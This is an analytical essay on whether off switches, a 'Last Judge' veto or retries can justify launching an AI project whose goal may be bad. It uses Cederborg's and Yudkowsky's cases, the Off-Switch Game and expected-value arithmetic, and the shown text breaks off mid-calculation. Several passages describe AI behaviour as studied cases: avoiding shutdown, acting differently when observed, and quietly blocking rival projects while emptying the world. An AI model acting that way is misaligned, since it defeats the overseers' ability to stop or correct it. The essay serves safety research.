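# Can a shutdown, retry or correction mechanism justify starting a risky AI project?

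## The question, the last judge, and the two positions

A fallback is any mechanism meant to stop, undo or correct an AI project after it has begun, such as an off switch, a person with a veto over the launch, or a plan for trying again. People who worry about powerful AI propose fallbacks because a project can go wrong in ways its builders did not foresee. Few of them doubt that a working fallback is good to have. The harder question is whether a fallback that might fail can make it acceptable to start a project whose result might be terrible.

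Thomas Cederborg, who studies the goals that people propose to give to powerful AI, poses the question with a deliberately absurd case. Bill is a well-meaning designer who shares your values, but he has somehow come to believe that it would be good to build an AI that maximises suffering, and he starts a project to do so. Because he is careful, he adds what Cederborg calls a do-over button, which may let him try again if the outcome is bad. Cederborg concludes that Bill still should not start the project, even though the button might save everybody.

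The absurdity is useful because nobody disputes that Bill's goal is bad, which leaves only the button to discuss. In realistic cases, people also argue about whether the goal is bad, and that distracts them from the button.

### Hitting the target and missing it

Bill's project can fail in two unrelated ways. His engineers might define suffering incorrectly, so that the AI fills the available matter with tiny pictures of sad faces. Or a fault that has nothing to do with suffering might leave it making molecular squiggles, a standard example in this field of a worthless goal. Both are implementation failures, meaning that the AI ends up with a goal other than the one its builders intended. The intended goal is the project's alignment target. The term excludes limited systems that people might build only to buy time and that play no part in deciding a later AI's goal. A project succeeds if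 it hits its alignment target, whether or not the result is good. If Bill succeeds, his AI will maximise something a reasonable person would recognise as suffering.

Cederborg tells these cases apart by imagining the finished AI sealed inside a lifeless region of space and asking whether it matters if the AI gets more resources. If the AI makes squiggles or sad faces, the extra resources make little difference, because turning matter into squiggles is about as good as destroying it. If the AI creates suffering, destroying the matter would be far better.

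Better engineering fixes only implementation failures. Showing Bill that he does not know how to give an AI any particular goal can stop him, but that argument fails once he learns how. From then on, every improvement in his technique makes the worst outcome more likely. The remaining way to stop him is to persuade him that his target is bad, meaning that achieving it would be worse than never starting.

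The same holds for a goal that sounds kinder. Dave, another of Cederborg's designers, wants an AI that reduces suffering. On any reasonable definition of suffering, the surest way to reduce it is to leave nobody alive to suffer, so if Dave succeeds, everyone dies. The test is to offer the AI extra resources if it leaves the solar system alone, except to prevent anyone there from building another AI. A squiggle-maker would accept. An AI with Dave's goal would refuse, because accepting would let much suffering continue (assuming it could not use the resources to prevent even more suffering elsewhere). So an AI that agrees to spare humanity is proof that Dave's project failed. A refusal would not prove that it succeeded, since some botched AIs might refuse as well.

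Suppose Bill and Dave apply for the same funding, and both are honest and have clever fallbacks. It still seems very important not to fund Bill, which would make no sense if the fallbacks had made the choice of target irrelevant.

Neither project is a real threat, because everyone can see what is wrong with it. Cederborg worries about targets that look good. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) examines one such target, a 2016 proposal under which a simulated delegate for each living person would negotiate over what the AI should do. The delegates must bargain as though a lottery among their votes will decide the matter, although it will not. If a tiny group of fanatics sincerely believes that heretics deserve the worst punishment possible, their delegates will vote for it, and everyone else's delegates must treat those few votes as a real chance of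 its happening. To remove that chance, the other delegates agree to vote for a lesser punishment, which can still be horrific if a clever AI can think of something far worse. The rules therefore give extra power to people who want to hurt others for its own sake. Nobody seems to have pointed this out for about seven years, and the entry that describes the proposal now carries a note about it.

In the discussion of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg (2025) hoped that nobody would ever build an autonomous AI with a goal drawn from the whole of humanity, but thought it unsafe to assume this. Even if the first powerful systems only follow instructions, someone might build such an AI later.

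### Ways back, and a way that is not one

Fallbacks differ in when they act and in what remains after they are used. A veto comes before launch, when somebody examines the finished design, or a prediction of what it would do, and decides whether to launch it. If the veto works, the AI never acts in the world, but the veto holder has only a forecast to judge by. An off switch is used during operation. Its holder can look at real consequences, but by then some have already happened, and the system may be able to affect whether anyone reaches the switch.

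A retry means stopping after a bad result and starting again with a changed design. Bill's button combines a stop with a retry. Correction is more ambitious because it changes a running system's goal or behaviour without abandoning the project. Like stopping an AI, correcting it requires people to know that something is wrong, but they also need some idea of what would be right.

If any of these mechanisms works, the bad target no longer determines what happens. Designers sometimes propose a different precaution, softening the goal so that the AI pursues it gently, which is easy to mistake for a fallback. Cederborg shows the difference by supposing that Dave has a perfectly softened AI. Its goal is to reduce suffering, but it sincerely avoids anything its designers would find alarming, weird, sudden or manipulative. People under its care live very long and very happy lives. It offers a course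 of guided self-discovery to anyone who asks, and those who take it find life more fulfilling and mostly come to feel that one child is enough. The AI tricks nobody into taking the course, but word spreads that it is very good, and a few more people ask each year.

The same AI declines to help with any dramatic enhancement of human beings, honestly explaining that such enhancement would bring rapid social change and more suffering. It also blocks any other AI project that would upset society, because its designers wanted no drastic action by any AI. The world slowly empties of people without the AI breaking a single rule. Cederborg adds that a real system would find a cleverer and less obvious way to reach the same outcome.

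Softening dilutes a bad aim without changing its direction. A slow disaster leaves more time than a fast one to use a separate off switch. But then the rescue comes from the off switch rather than the softening, and in Dave's world the AI has closed off some of the other sources of rescue. Cederborg concludes that, because the softener only dilutes the bad part and the do-over button might fail, even a project with both is not justified in aiming at a bad target.

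### The last judge

The best-known fallback in this debate comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky, who worked at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what a project should do with a superintelligence once it had solved the technical problem of giving one a stable goal. He thought a short list of moral principles would leave out most of what people care about. He also saw a flaw in obeying instructions, which he illustrated with a man named Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B, and handing him box A does not help him.

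Yudkowsky proposed to apply that sense of wanting to everybody at once. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It would then act where those wishes agree. He meant this as a starting point. If the predicted wishes called for a different arrangement, the AI would replace itself with that arrangement. If people turned out not to want the AI at all, it would shut down in an orderly way. He complained that other would-be designers, each with a favourite set of principles, never included an emergency exit in case the principles were wrong.

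That exit is only as reliable as the prediction behind it. The AI could also work as designed and still harm people. To guard against this, the builders could have the AI forecast the outcome of its own rule, then inspect the forecast while they can still call off the launch. Yudkowsky saw a drawback in this. Any future much better than the present will contain something that shocks people today, so a squeamish inspector would reject that future. An American of 1800 may well be horrified by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists of the time would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

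So if anyone is to look at the predicted outcome, it should be somebody chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. Yudkowsky called this person the Last Judge. The judge can only return a 1 or a 0 and cannot ask for amendments.

The channel is narrow because, he argued, programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger say in humanity's future than anyone else. To find a fair rule, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly wanted not to ruin the world. He would not want them to check whether humanity ended up Muslim and adjust the design until it did. He could accept their decision to stop, because a person may always refuse to take part in something, or halt work already begun, and a refusal does not dictate what should happen instead. He concluded, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Enough refusals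 in a row would amount to steering, so he would allow a project only about three tries.

In the terms used above, Yudkowsky's off switch is a veto. He thought the builders must at some point make the last decision and set the AI irrevocably in motion. At any time before that, he wrote, one can say no "and humanity will be no worse off than before."

If that clause is true, starting a project commits nobody to anything, and only the last decision matters. For it to be true, the judge has to recognise a bad outcome, the system has to wait for the judge's answer, people have to act on that answer, and the halted project has to leave the world roughly as it was before. Yudkowsky states the claim without arguing for it.

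Yudkowsky also answered an objection to the AI's goal by pointing to the Last Judge, which was only a fallback. A reader, Christian Rovner, worried that under this scheme a majority of humanity, suitably extrapolated, might vote to strip the minority of its rights. Yudkowsky conceded that the AI had "the theoretical power to do arbitrarily awful things" if the extrapolation went wrong, but replied that the Last Judge would have to say yes first. He argued that writing a bill of rights into the goal would be steering, so the most the builders could add was a judge with an off switch.

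Yudkowsky held that the programmers must craft the best starting point they can, even with a last judge. He was unsure whether the judge would be needed at all, and he warned that one would be hard to set up safely. His later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which he and others last revised in 2023, is even more cautious. It offers the proposal to those who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI on complicated targets. That condition protects against implementation failure but not against the possibility that the target itself is bad.

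### The two positions

Cederborg argues that no fallback can make it acceptable to start an AI project with a bad target. Hitting that target would be a catastrophe, perhaps one far worse than extinction, and no fallback is guaranteed to work. A careful person therefore cannot rule out that the project will hit its target while every safeguard fails. Even a solid-looking proof that the safeguards will hold most likely rests on an assumption that nobody has examined. The argument applies whichever fallback the builders have in mind.

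Cederborg also makes a logical point that is easier to accept. Whether a target is bad depends on what happens if the project succeeds, so replying that Dave has an off switch doesn't address the claim that Dave's target would kill everyone. Cederborg thinks one can dismiss this reply without considering it, and by the same standard Rovner did not get an answer. But Cederborg says that only the reply deserves dismissal. The off switch itself might save everyone from something much worse than death, and it might matter more than the whole study of alignment targets.

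Cederborg (2023), in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, draws the same distinction for a judge who is an idealised model of a person. He does not object to adding such a judge, which could protect an ordinary member of the public from an implementation failure or a bad target, but he objects to relying on it. He compares the judge to a seatbelt, which helps a sane driver but endangers one who believes that it makes crashes harmless. He also compares it to brakes, which prevent crashes and so can let a driver reach a place where something worse than a crash will happen. Similarly, a judge who stopped every botched version of Bill's AI and then approved the one that worked would not have helped Bill's victims.

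Cederborg applies his verdict even to builders who suspect that their target may be bad and add a judge for that reason. If the target is in fact bad, he says, they were wrong to start, even though they thought it might be good. He still has hope for them, because they will probably listen when somebody finds the flaw. But nobody can follow the advice "Do not start if the target is bad" without knowing whether the target is bad, and builders have only some degree of confidence that it is good.

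The opposing view starts from that gap, and an early form of it appears in Yudkowsky's reply to Rovner. At full strength, the argument is roughly this. Nobody who begins such a project is certain that the target is good. If the mere possibility of a failed fallback rules out starting whenever the target might be bad, it rules out every project, including those that would have turned out very well. Holding back isn't guaranteed to be safe either. When Yudkowsky wrote, he believed that careless builders would eventually destroy humanity by accident, though nobody knew when. Someone in that position has to weigh the risk of starting against the risk of waiting, and a fallback that stops most bad outcomes changes that comparison a great deal. The fallback is good enough if it is reliable enough given what the project might destroy and what it might achieve. With everyone's life at stake, that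 standard is severe, and Bill's button may fall far short of it, but some fallback could in principle meet it.

A defender of this view can also apply Cederborg's own standard to his preferred remedy. Studying a target closely may not reveal its flaws, as the seven quiet years of the parliamentary proposal suggest, and Cederborg says that such research might fail or come too late. If a safeguard must be certain to work before anyone may rely on it, then no amount of analysis can justify starting either. Cederborg could accept that, but he would then be arguing against starting any project of this kind until somebody finds a way to be sure. That position is coherent, but it is a much broader claim than the one about Bill.

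The two sides have little to dispute about Bill himself. His target is certainly bad, so stopping can at best put the world back where it was, and he could have achieved that by not starting. A retry might lead him to a better target, but he could look for one without building this one first. The two sides disagree about builders who think their target is probably good, but who may be mistaken and have some means of stopping if they are.

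That disagreement involves two questions, how much the fallback is worth and whether starting the project is permissible. On the opposing view, a valuable enough fallback makes starting permissible. Cederborg treats the questions as separate and gives a case where their answers differ. Suppose that Bill's project is going ahead whatever anyone says. Bill should not have started it, but other people still have every reason to build him the best button they can, because it might hold until he finally sees that the target was the mistake.

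## What a fallback adds to the expected value of starting

Part of this dispute is arithmetic. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A fallback can have a positive expected value even when the project that relies on it has a negative one.

A decision maker has three choices: not starting, starting without a fallback, and starting with one. Not starting is the baseline and counts as zero. (If rivals may start a similar project, the baseline is worse than that, but suppose for now that there are none.) Suppose also that the project will hit its alignment target, so that the only doubt is whether the target is good. Let p be the probability that it is good, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. Starting without a fallback is then worth

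pG − (1 − p)L.

A fallback stops a bad outcome with probability r, its catch rate, so the loss gets through only in the remaining 1 − r of bad cases. It also stops some good outcomes, with probability f, its false alarm rate, so the gain survives in only 1 − f of good cases. Building and running it costs c whatever happens. If stopping the project puts the world back where it was, which is a generous assumption, starting with the fallback is worth

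p(1 − f)G − (1 − p)(1 − r)L − c.

Suppose, for illustration, that some builders are 90% confident in their target, and that a good outcome is worth 100 and a bad one −10,000. Without a fallback, the expected gain is 90 and the expected loss is 1,000, so starting is worth −910. Now suppose they add a fallback that takes 1 off the value of every outcome and wrongly stops one good outcome in ten, which lowers the expected gain to 81. If the fallback catches 90% of bad outcomes, the expected loss falls to 100, and starting is worth 81 − 100 − 1 = −20. If it catches 95%, the expected loss falls to 50, and starting is worth 81 − 50 − 1 = +30.

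The catch rate at which starting breaks even is

r = 1 − [p(1 − f)G − c] / [(1 − p)L],

which for these builders is 1 − 80/1,000, or 0.92.

### Valuable, but not valuable enough

At a catch rate of 0.90, the fallback raises the project's expected value from −910 to −20. That gain of 890 is almost nine times the value of the good outcome the builders hope for, but starting the project is still worse than not starting it.

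A fallback must catch a far larger share of catastrophes to justify starting a project than to be worth adding to one that will go ahead anyway. If the project is going ahead anyway, the losses the fallback prevents only have to outweigh its cost and its false alarms, which here means any catch rate above 1%. A fallback that catches 2% of catastrophes is therefore worth adding when the project can't be prevented, but someone who can still call it off should insist on more than 92%.

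Misses also matter much more than false alarms. With these stakes, each additional percentage point of bad outcomes stopped adds 10 to the expected value of starting, while each additional percentage point of good outcomes stopped subtracts 0.9. A jumpy fallback that stops 99% of bad outcomes and 60% of good ones gives starting an expected value of +25, compared with −20 for the more discriminating fallback. Yudkowsky was right that a squeamish Last Judge has a downside, but that downside is relatively small when the possible loss is a hundred times the possible gain.

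A high false alarm rate does little harm only while people keep obeying the judge. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg describes sensible builders whose judge keeps refusing to approve the launch. They reasonably conclude that it is malfunctioning, and because they fear that a rival will launch something terrible, they disable it and go ahead. Frequent false alarms can therefore prevent the judge from stopping bad launches it would otherwise have caught.

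The catch rate is also hard to know. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. The expected value changes in direct proportion to r, so builders who are unsure of r can use their average estimate. Suppose their fallback works perfectly if all its design assumptions are true and does nothing otherwise. The average catch rate is then the probability that the assumptions are all true, and starting is worthwhile only if the chance that one is false is at most 8%. Cederborg remarks that a solid-looking safety argument probably rests on an unexamined assumption. Even if he overstates this, it is a serious objection when the limit is 8%.

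Confidence in the target matters even more. If the builders could justifiably raise p from 0.90 to 0.99, the break-even catch rate would fall from 0.92 to about 0.12. If p were 0.50, the break-even rate would be about 0.991. This supports Cederborg's preferred remedy of studying the target. Such research might instead lower the builders' confidence, but they would then know they need a much better fallback or a different target.

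### When the target is certainly bad

For Bill's project p is zero. There is no good outcome to gain, and so none for a false alarm to spoil. Starting with a fallback is worth

−(1 − r)L − c.

If Bill's button works 99% of the time and the other numbers stay the same, starting is worth −101. If it never fails, starting is worth −1, because the button only restores the situation he was already in and he has still paid for it. Not starting is therefore better at every catch rate.

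Cederborg's conclusion about Bill is right, then, but it doesn't need his premise that any fallback may fail. Bill shouldn't start even with a guaranteed button, because he has nothing to gain by starting. For the builders who are 90% confident, the premise is true but isn't enough to rule out starting. A fallback with a catch rate of 0.95 misses one catastrophe in twenty, but on the numbers above they still do better by starting.

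This can apply even when the target isn't certain to be bad. If p(1 − f)G is smaller than c, the expected gain doesn't cover the cost of the fallback, and no catch rate can make the project worth starting. In the example, that happens when p is below about 1.1%.

The one exception is a project that produces some separate benefit, such as something useful that Bill's engineers might learn. If the button is perfect, that benefit only has to exceed the cost of the button, but with a 99% button it has to exceed 101, more than a good target would have been worth. The benefit also counts only if the engineers couldn't have got it more safely, say by practising on a harmless goal or by waiting.

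All this assumes that the person doing the calculation knows the target is bad. Bill doesn't know this, so he would put p close to 1 and the project would look excellent to him. The calculation can help a funder who sees his mistake, but it can't help Bill. Cederborg also sets p to zero when judging builders who only suspect that their target is bad, but those builders had to decide with p somewhere between 0 and 1, where the catch rate matters.

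### Why an extra option shouldn't hurt

It may seem odd that starting with a good fallback can be worse than doing nothing, since an extra option ought to be harmless. For an ideal chooser, it is. Let U be the value of the project's outcome, and suppose the chooser has a free and perfect fallback. She lets the outcome happen if U is positive and stops it otherwise, so she gets whichever is larger, U or zero. Writing E for the expected value,

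E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the highest expected value she can get if she must decide in advance. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least zero, so its average is at least the average of U and at least zero. In the example, the left side is 90 and the right side is 0.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves the same inequality for a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. If she knows what the plan is worth to her and chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two is the smaller of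 the expected loss she prevents and the expected gain she allows. For the builders in the example, those are 1,000 and 90, so starting with a perfect, free fallback is worth 90 more than not starting, which is their best option without one.

They compare their result to an older theorem about information. The British statistician I. J. Good published it in 1967, and Torsell sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024). A person must choose one of several acts without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. She can choose now, or make an observation first without giving anything up. Good proved that, by her own estimate, observing first has at least as high an expected value as choosing now. It is higher unless the same acts are best whatever she observes.

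The proof rests on a fact about sums. Let f(j, k) be the contribution that act j makes to expected value through the cases in which she observes result k (this f has nothing to do with the false alarm rate). Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

She picks the best act for each result on the left, and a single act for all of them on the right. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to taxation. A government that wants the highest total income can impose one tax regime on every state or give each state the regime that works best there. The tailored scheme does at least as well as any uniform one in each state, so it does at least as well overall.

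Torsell traces versions of the argument from before Good to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson's work of 1931 and a 1954 book by L. J. Savage. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the argument to evidence that shifts a person's beliefs without making anything certain. Such evidence is closer to what a judge would get from a forecast of an AI's behaviour.

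Starting with the 90% fallback has an expected value of −20 because launching is expected to lose value even when the fallback raises no alarm. We can treat the fallback as an observation made before launch, which either raises an alarm or doesn't. If it doesn't, the probability that the target is bad drops from 10% to about 1.2%, but launching still has an expected value of about −23, because a 1.2% chance of losing 10,000 outweighs a near-certain gain of 100. Someone still free to decide would therefore call off the launch with or without an alarm, so the observation is worth nothing to her.

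With the 95% fallback, if the alarm stays silent, the chance that the target is bad is 0.6% and launching has an expected value of about +38. The alarm now matters to the decision, because its silence is a good reason to launch.

The −20 is therefore the value of one plan, launching unless there is an alarm. No ideal chooser with the weaker fallback would adopt that plan. Good's theorem applies to someone who can still decline to launch when no alarm sounds, but not to someone who has already committed to launching in that case.

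### What the guarantee assumes

Ahmed and Salow make Good's assumptions explicit. The observation must take no money or time and close off no opportunities, and making it must not affect whether any available act would succeed. The chooser must maximise expected utility and update her beliefs by conditioning on what she has learned.

Each of these conditions can fail for a real fallback. Watching a running AI involves a loss if some of the harm happens before anyone sees it. An AI that behaves differently when observed violates the condition that observation changes nothing. Builders who have spent years on a project may not revise their beliefs as they should.

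A chooser can follow Good's rules and still do badly by looking if she sees imprecisely. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with a single hand that has sixty possible positions. You can judge its position only to within one step either way. You may buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you buy the even bet and lose. If the hand is at an even position, the same reasoning leads you to buy the odd bet and lose. In both cases you would have done better not to look. Ahmed and Salow admit that the example depends on a disputed account of what people learn from a glance, but the worry also applies to a judge who can tell only roughly what an AI would do.

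They conclude that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is worthwhile only when it achieves this. A fallback that fires at random doesn't achieve it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about a robot whose off switch goes off by chance, whether or not its plan is good. Waiting for such a switch is never better than choosing the better of acting and stopping. In the example, a fallback that stops 90% of all projects, good and bad alike, has the same catch rate as before, but starting with it is worth −92. It prevents most catastrophes only because it stops most projects, and not starting at all would be better.

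A person who tries to choose well but sometimes errs falls between the ideal chooser and the lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. They find that when the human is unreliable enough, the robot does better not to wait for her decision. It should act if its plan looks good on average and switch itself off if the plan looks bad. The builders with the 90% fallback are in the second position because their project looks bad on average and their fallback isn't reliable enough to change that, so they should not start.

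A mistaken estimate can make an extra option harmful, as in Cederborg's warning about the seatbelt. Suppose the builders believe that their catch rate is 0.95 when it is really 0.85. They start because they expect a value of +30, but the true expected value is −70. Without the fallback, they would not have started, and the value would have been zero.

The guarantee also applies only to a single chooser or a team with one shared goal, not to rivals who react to each other's fallbacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI who share the same payoff but each know things the other doesn't. In this game, more information never lowers their expected payoff if both play optimally, although the AI's best move is sometimes to avoid being shut down.

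### How bad the worst case is

Businesses routinely estimate the value of being able to quit a project. *Valuing an Option to Abandon* gives a hypothetical example in which Disney invests 250 million dollars in a time-share project with expected cash flows worth 254 million. Disney may sell its share back to the developer for 150 million at any time in the next five years. The project is worth 4 million without this right, and the right adds to that. Disney can price the right because the contract fixes what it will recover and it can't lose more than it put in. Someone starting a powerful AI has no guarantee of what a shutdown would recover, or that the losses won't exceed the investment.

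The verdict depends heavily on the size of the possible loss. The table keeps every other number from the example and changes only L.

| Loss if the target is bad | Value without a fallback | Value with a 95% catch rate | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −10 | +75 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | −910 | +30 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | −9,910 | −420 | 0.992 |
| 1,000,000 | −99,910 | −4,920 | 0.9992 |

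Each time L grows tenfold, the share of bad outcomes that the fallback can acceptably miss shrinks tenfold. Two people who agree on everything about the fallback can still disagree about starting if one thinks the worst case is a hundred times worse than the other does.

Disagreement on this scale is plausible. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much risk of immediate human extinction a benevolent planner would accept for AI that can do all economically valuable work. They assume growth of 1.75% a year without such AI and, say, 30% with it. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, measured by θ (theta). At θ = 1, the benefit of getting richer has no upper limit, and with a discount rate of 3% the planner accepts a 45% chance of extinction. At θ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, the benefit is limited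 and the planner accepts only 0.28%. (Their text prints this as 0.0028%, but the table behind it gives 0.0028 as a proportion.) At θ = 2, the planner accepts about one chance in 87,000.

To convert these figures into catch rates, suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI would kill everyone, and that the fallback is free and never raises a false alarm. At θ = 1, the planner would start without any fallback. At θ = 1.5, the fallback would have to catch about 97.5% of the disasters, and at θ = 2 about 99.99%. Extinction is the worst outcome that Growiec and Prettner consider, and the required catch rate would be higher for an outcome far worse than that.

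Builders who don't know how large L is should use its average, which a small chance of an extreme loss can dominate. Suppose the builders in the example think a bad outcome would probably mean a loss of 10,000, but see a 1% chance that the loss would be a thousand times larger. The average loss is then about 110,000, and the break-even catch rate rises from 0.92 to about 0.993.

If L has no upper limit, no imperfect fallback is good enough. One that catches 99.9% of bad outcomes is inadequate once L exceeds 800,000, and a better one only raises that threshold. Cederborg's premise that any fallback might fail would then be sufficient after all, but it would also rule out starting even for builders who were 99.9999% sure of their target, which is the opposing side's objection to it.

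Growiec and Prettner face the reverse problem. With θ at 0.7, the future with AI is infinitely valuable in many of their cases, and the planner accepts any risk of extinction short of certainty. In some cases the future without AI is infinitely valuable too, and they mark the tolerable risk as undefined. With infinite values, better evidence about the target or the fallback no longer affects the answer. A critic of fallbacks arguing from expected value therefore needs a very large but finite loss. Some catch rate short of perfection would then be enough to justify starting, though perhaps nobody could achieve or verify it.

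So far r has stayed fixed while L grew. If worse outcomes are easier to recognise, r should rise with L, and the danger may not grow at all. In the model of human error that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the chance of a miss falls exponentially as the loss grows, so the expected damage from misses eventually shrinks towards zero. In reality, this requires the judge to see how much is at stake. A judge looking at the world under Dave's softened AI would see mostly long, happy lives and would have little reason to stop it.

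## Whether the fault is noticed in time

A fallback can help only if someone recognises the fault before the harm happens. A judge looking at Dave's softened AI could have a perfect off switch and never use it. To catch a fault, someone must notice it in time, the people in charge must decide to stop the project, and the system must then stop. The catch rate therefore can't exceed the probability that someone notices in time, however good the switch is. If each step succeeds 97% of the time once the earlier ones have, the catch rate is 0.97³, or about 0.91, just short of the 0.92 that the builders in the earlier example need.

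### A judge who shares the mistake

An ordinary person may not understand a forecast of what a powerful AI would do to the world, so designers can instead give the veto to an extrapolated judge, an idealised model of that person. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg objects that the model may not resemble the person in the ways that matter. There are a great many ways of mapping a person to another mind, and none is objectively correct, so even a very clever AI can't find the right one. The mind that holds the veto therefore depends on the procedure the designers chose.

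Small details of the procedure can greatly change the outcome. Cederborg returns to the proposal in which delegates bargain over what the AI should do, and adds a second, slightly larger group of fanatics. One of this group's holy laws forbids bargaining with heretics, and another requires them to do anything that will get their children raised in the faith. How the procedure resolves that conflict determines whether their delegates bargain, and therefore which group's religion ends up organising the universe. A judge produced by a similar procedure could be just as sensitive to that procedure's details.

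His main example of a failed judge concerns Steve, who works on an AI project and agrees to be the person modelled. The procedure relies on an unexamined and false assumption about what kind of thing a human mind is, so it models something that depends on the details of Steve's neurons but isn't Steve. The resulting mind is very intelligent and understands exactly what has happened. It dislikes the project's target, but it also knows that the thing it came from wasn't human, which makes it deeply uncomfortable about blocking anything that humans have started. The discomfort outweighs the dislike, so it approves the launch through reasoning Steve would never have used.

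Nobody else will object either. Steve doesn't see what is wrong with the target or the procedure, or he wouldn't have joined the project. The AI understands the situation, but its goal comes from the mistaken definitions, so it has no reason to treat them as mistakes. A powerful AI can then hurt Steve with the approval of the judge who was meant to represent him.

Cederborg argues that the judge may not object on learning that its own existence rests on a misunderstanding. Any procedure designed by ordinary people will rest on some misunderstandings, in his view, so finding one is not a warning sign.

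This judge is contrived, and Cederborg doesn't estimate how likely anything like it would be. The example shows that a judge can understand everything and still approve a catastrophe, so r is below 1, but it doesn't show that r is low. Showing that would require a reason to think that judges will fail on bad targets in particular, and another of Cederborg's examples gives such a reason.

Suppose the designers require the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it. A mind that approves of any procedure that produces it will always pass. Steve, properly extrapolated, might reject any procedure that favours such minds. In that case, his dislike of self-approving minds would cause the requirement to exclude every faithful version of him, and he may end up with a self-approving judge instead.

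The same requirement can hide a flaw in the target. Suppose the target is itself defined by extrapolating what people want. Even if the designers use different procedures for the target and the judge, both can rest on the same false assumption. A judge who understood the problem would object both to the target and to the procedure that produced the judge. The requirement therefore excludes judges who see the flaw and might have stopped the launch, leaving only those who miss it.

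Cederborg argues that no extrapolation distance is the correct one and that many errors get worse as the distance grows, so the designers can't simply extrapolate further until the judge is wise enough to see the flaw. Gaining the insight needed to see the flaw might also change the judge so much that the original person could no longer make sense of its views. Asking what a better-informed Steve would think of the procedure doesn't help either, because answering that requires a procedure for extrapolating Steve.

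To guard against bad extrapolation, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess, if people's extrapolated wishes were too unclear. This precaution would catch a confused answer, but it wouldn't be triggered in Steve's case, where the judge's answer is perfectly clear.

An ordinary human judge avoids the problems of extrapolation but can still share the builders' assumptions. A colleague of the builders has probably heard the same arguments for the target and found them convincing.

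Mistakes that the builders and the judge share lower the catch rate most on the projects most likely to reach the judge. Builders drop targets whose flaws they can see, so most of the bad targets that remain have flaws they missed. Suppose that, of 1,000 proposed targets, 900 are good, 90 have obvious flaws and 10 have hidden ones. The judge catches all the obvious flaws but only two of the hidden ones. Its catch rate over all 100 bad targets is 0.92, just what the builders in the example need. But careful builders would discard the 90 obviously flawed targets before the judge saw them. The only bad targets left would be the ten with hidden flaws, and the judge's catch rate would fall to 0.2.

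The builders' own care still helps, since about 99% of the remaining targets are good. But they would be wrong to combine that 99% with the judge's recorded catch rate of 92%. With the same gains, losses, costs and false alarm rate as before, that combination makes starting look worth about +79. At the true catch rate of 20%, starting is worth about zero.

For the same reason, adding judges may help less than expected. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of bad targets. If their errors are independent, they both miss only 1% of bad targets. If half of each judge's misses come from a shared assumption, they both miss a little over 5%, and a hundred such judges would still all miss 5%. Adding one judge who doesn't share the assumption would catch more bad targets than adding ninety-eight who do.

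Cederborg thinks that whether a judge helps an ordinary member of the public depends on the project's aim. If the aim gives people real influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts, a judge may well leave them better off. Without that influence, they have no reason to expect the AI to want to help them rather than hurt them, and a judge who stops only the botched versions may leave them worse off.

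### A judge who rejects a good future

Yudkowsky worried about the opposite error, that a squeamish judge would veto a good future. He imagined shocking changes such as the end of private property and everyone being moved into a computer whether they like it or not. Some shocking futures might be disasters and others improvements we can't yet appreciate, and a judge would have to work out which were which.

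Yudkowsky imagines an AI that grants every individual, including infants, their own extrapolated wish. An infant's mind may contain no wish to become an adult human, since that aim comes from its genes and parents. The AI might then help infants grow into something quite different. The Last Judge would see the bereft parents, read some wise-sounding philosophical justification, and have to decide whether this was a reason to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky thought this outcome would be wrong and didn't expect it to happen, but he said that if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't get all ten right.

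If good and bad futures are equally likely to shock the judge, shock doesn't help the judge tell them apart. An alarm's value as evidence depends on how much more likely it is when the target is bad than when it is good, which is the ratio of r to f. Choosing a tolerant judge lowers f but may also lower r, because someone who has learned to discount their own horror will also discount it when it is justified. Some bad futures also aren't shocking, so a judge who went by shock could veto a strange but excellent world and approve Dave's.

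### What an alarm means

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a target is bad once the judge has answered. Take builders who are 90% confident in their target, with a judge who catches 90% of bad targets and wrongly vetoes 10% of good ones. Among 1,000 such projects, 900 have good targets and 100 have bad ones. The judge vetoes 90 of the good projects and 90 of the bad ones, so half of all alarms are false. In symbols,

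P(bad | alarm) = (1 − p)r / [(1 − p)r + pf] = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5.

The judge approves the other 810 good projects and the other 10 bad ones:

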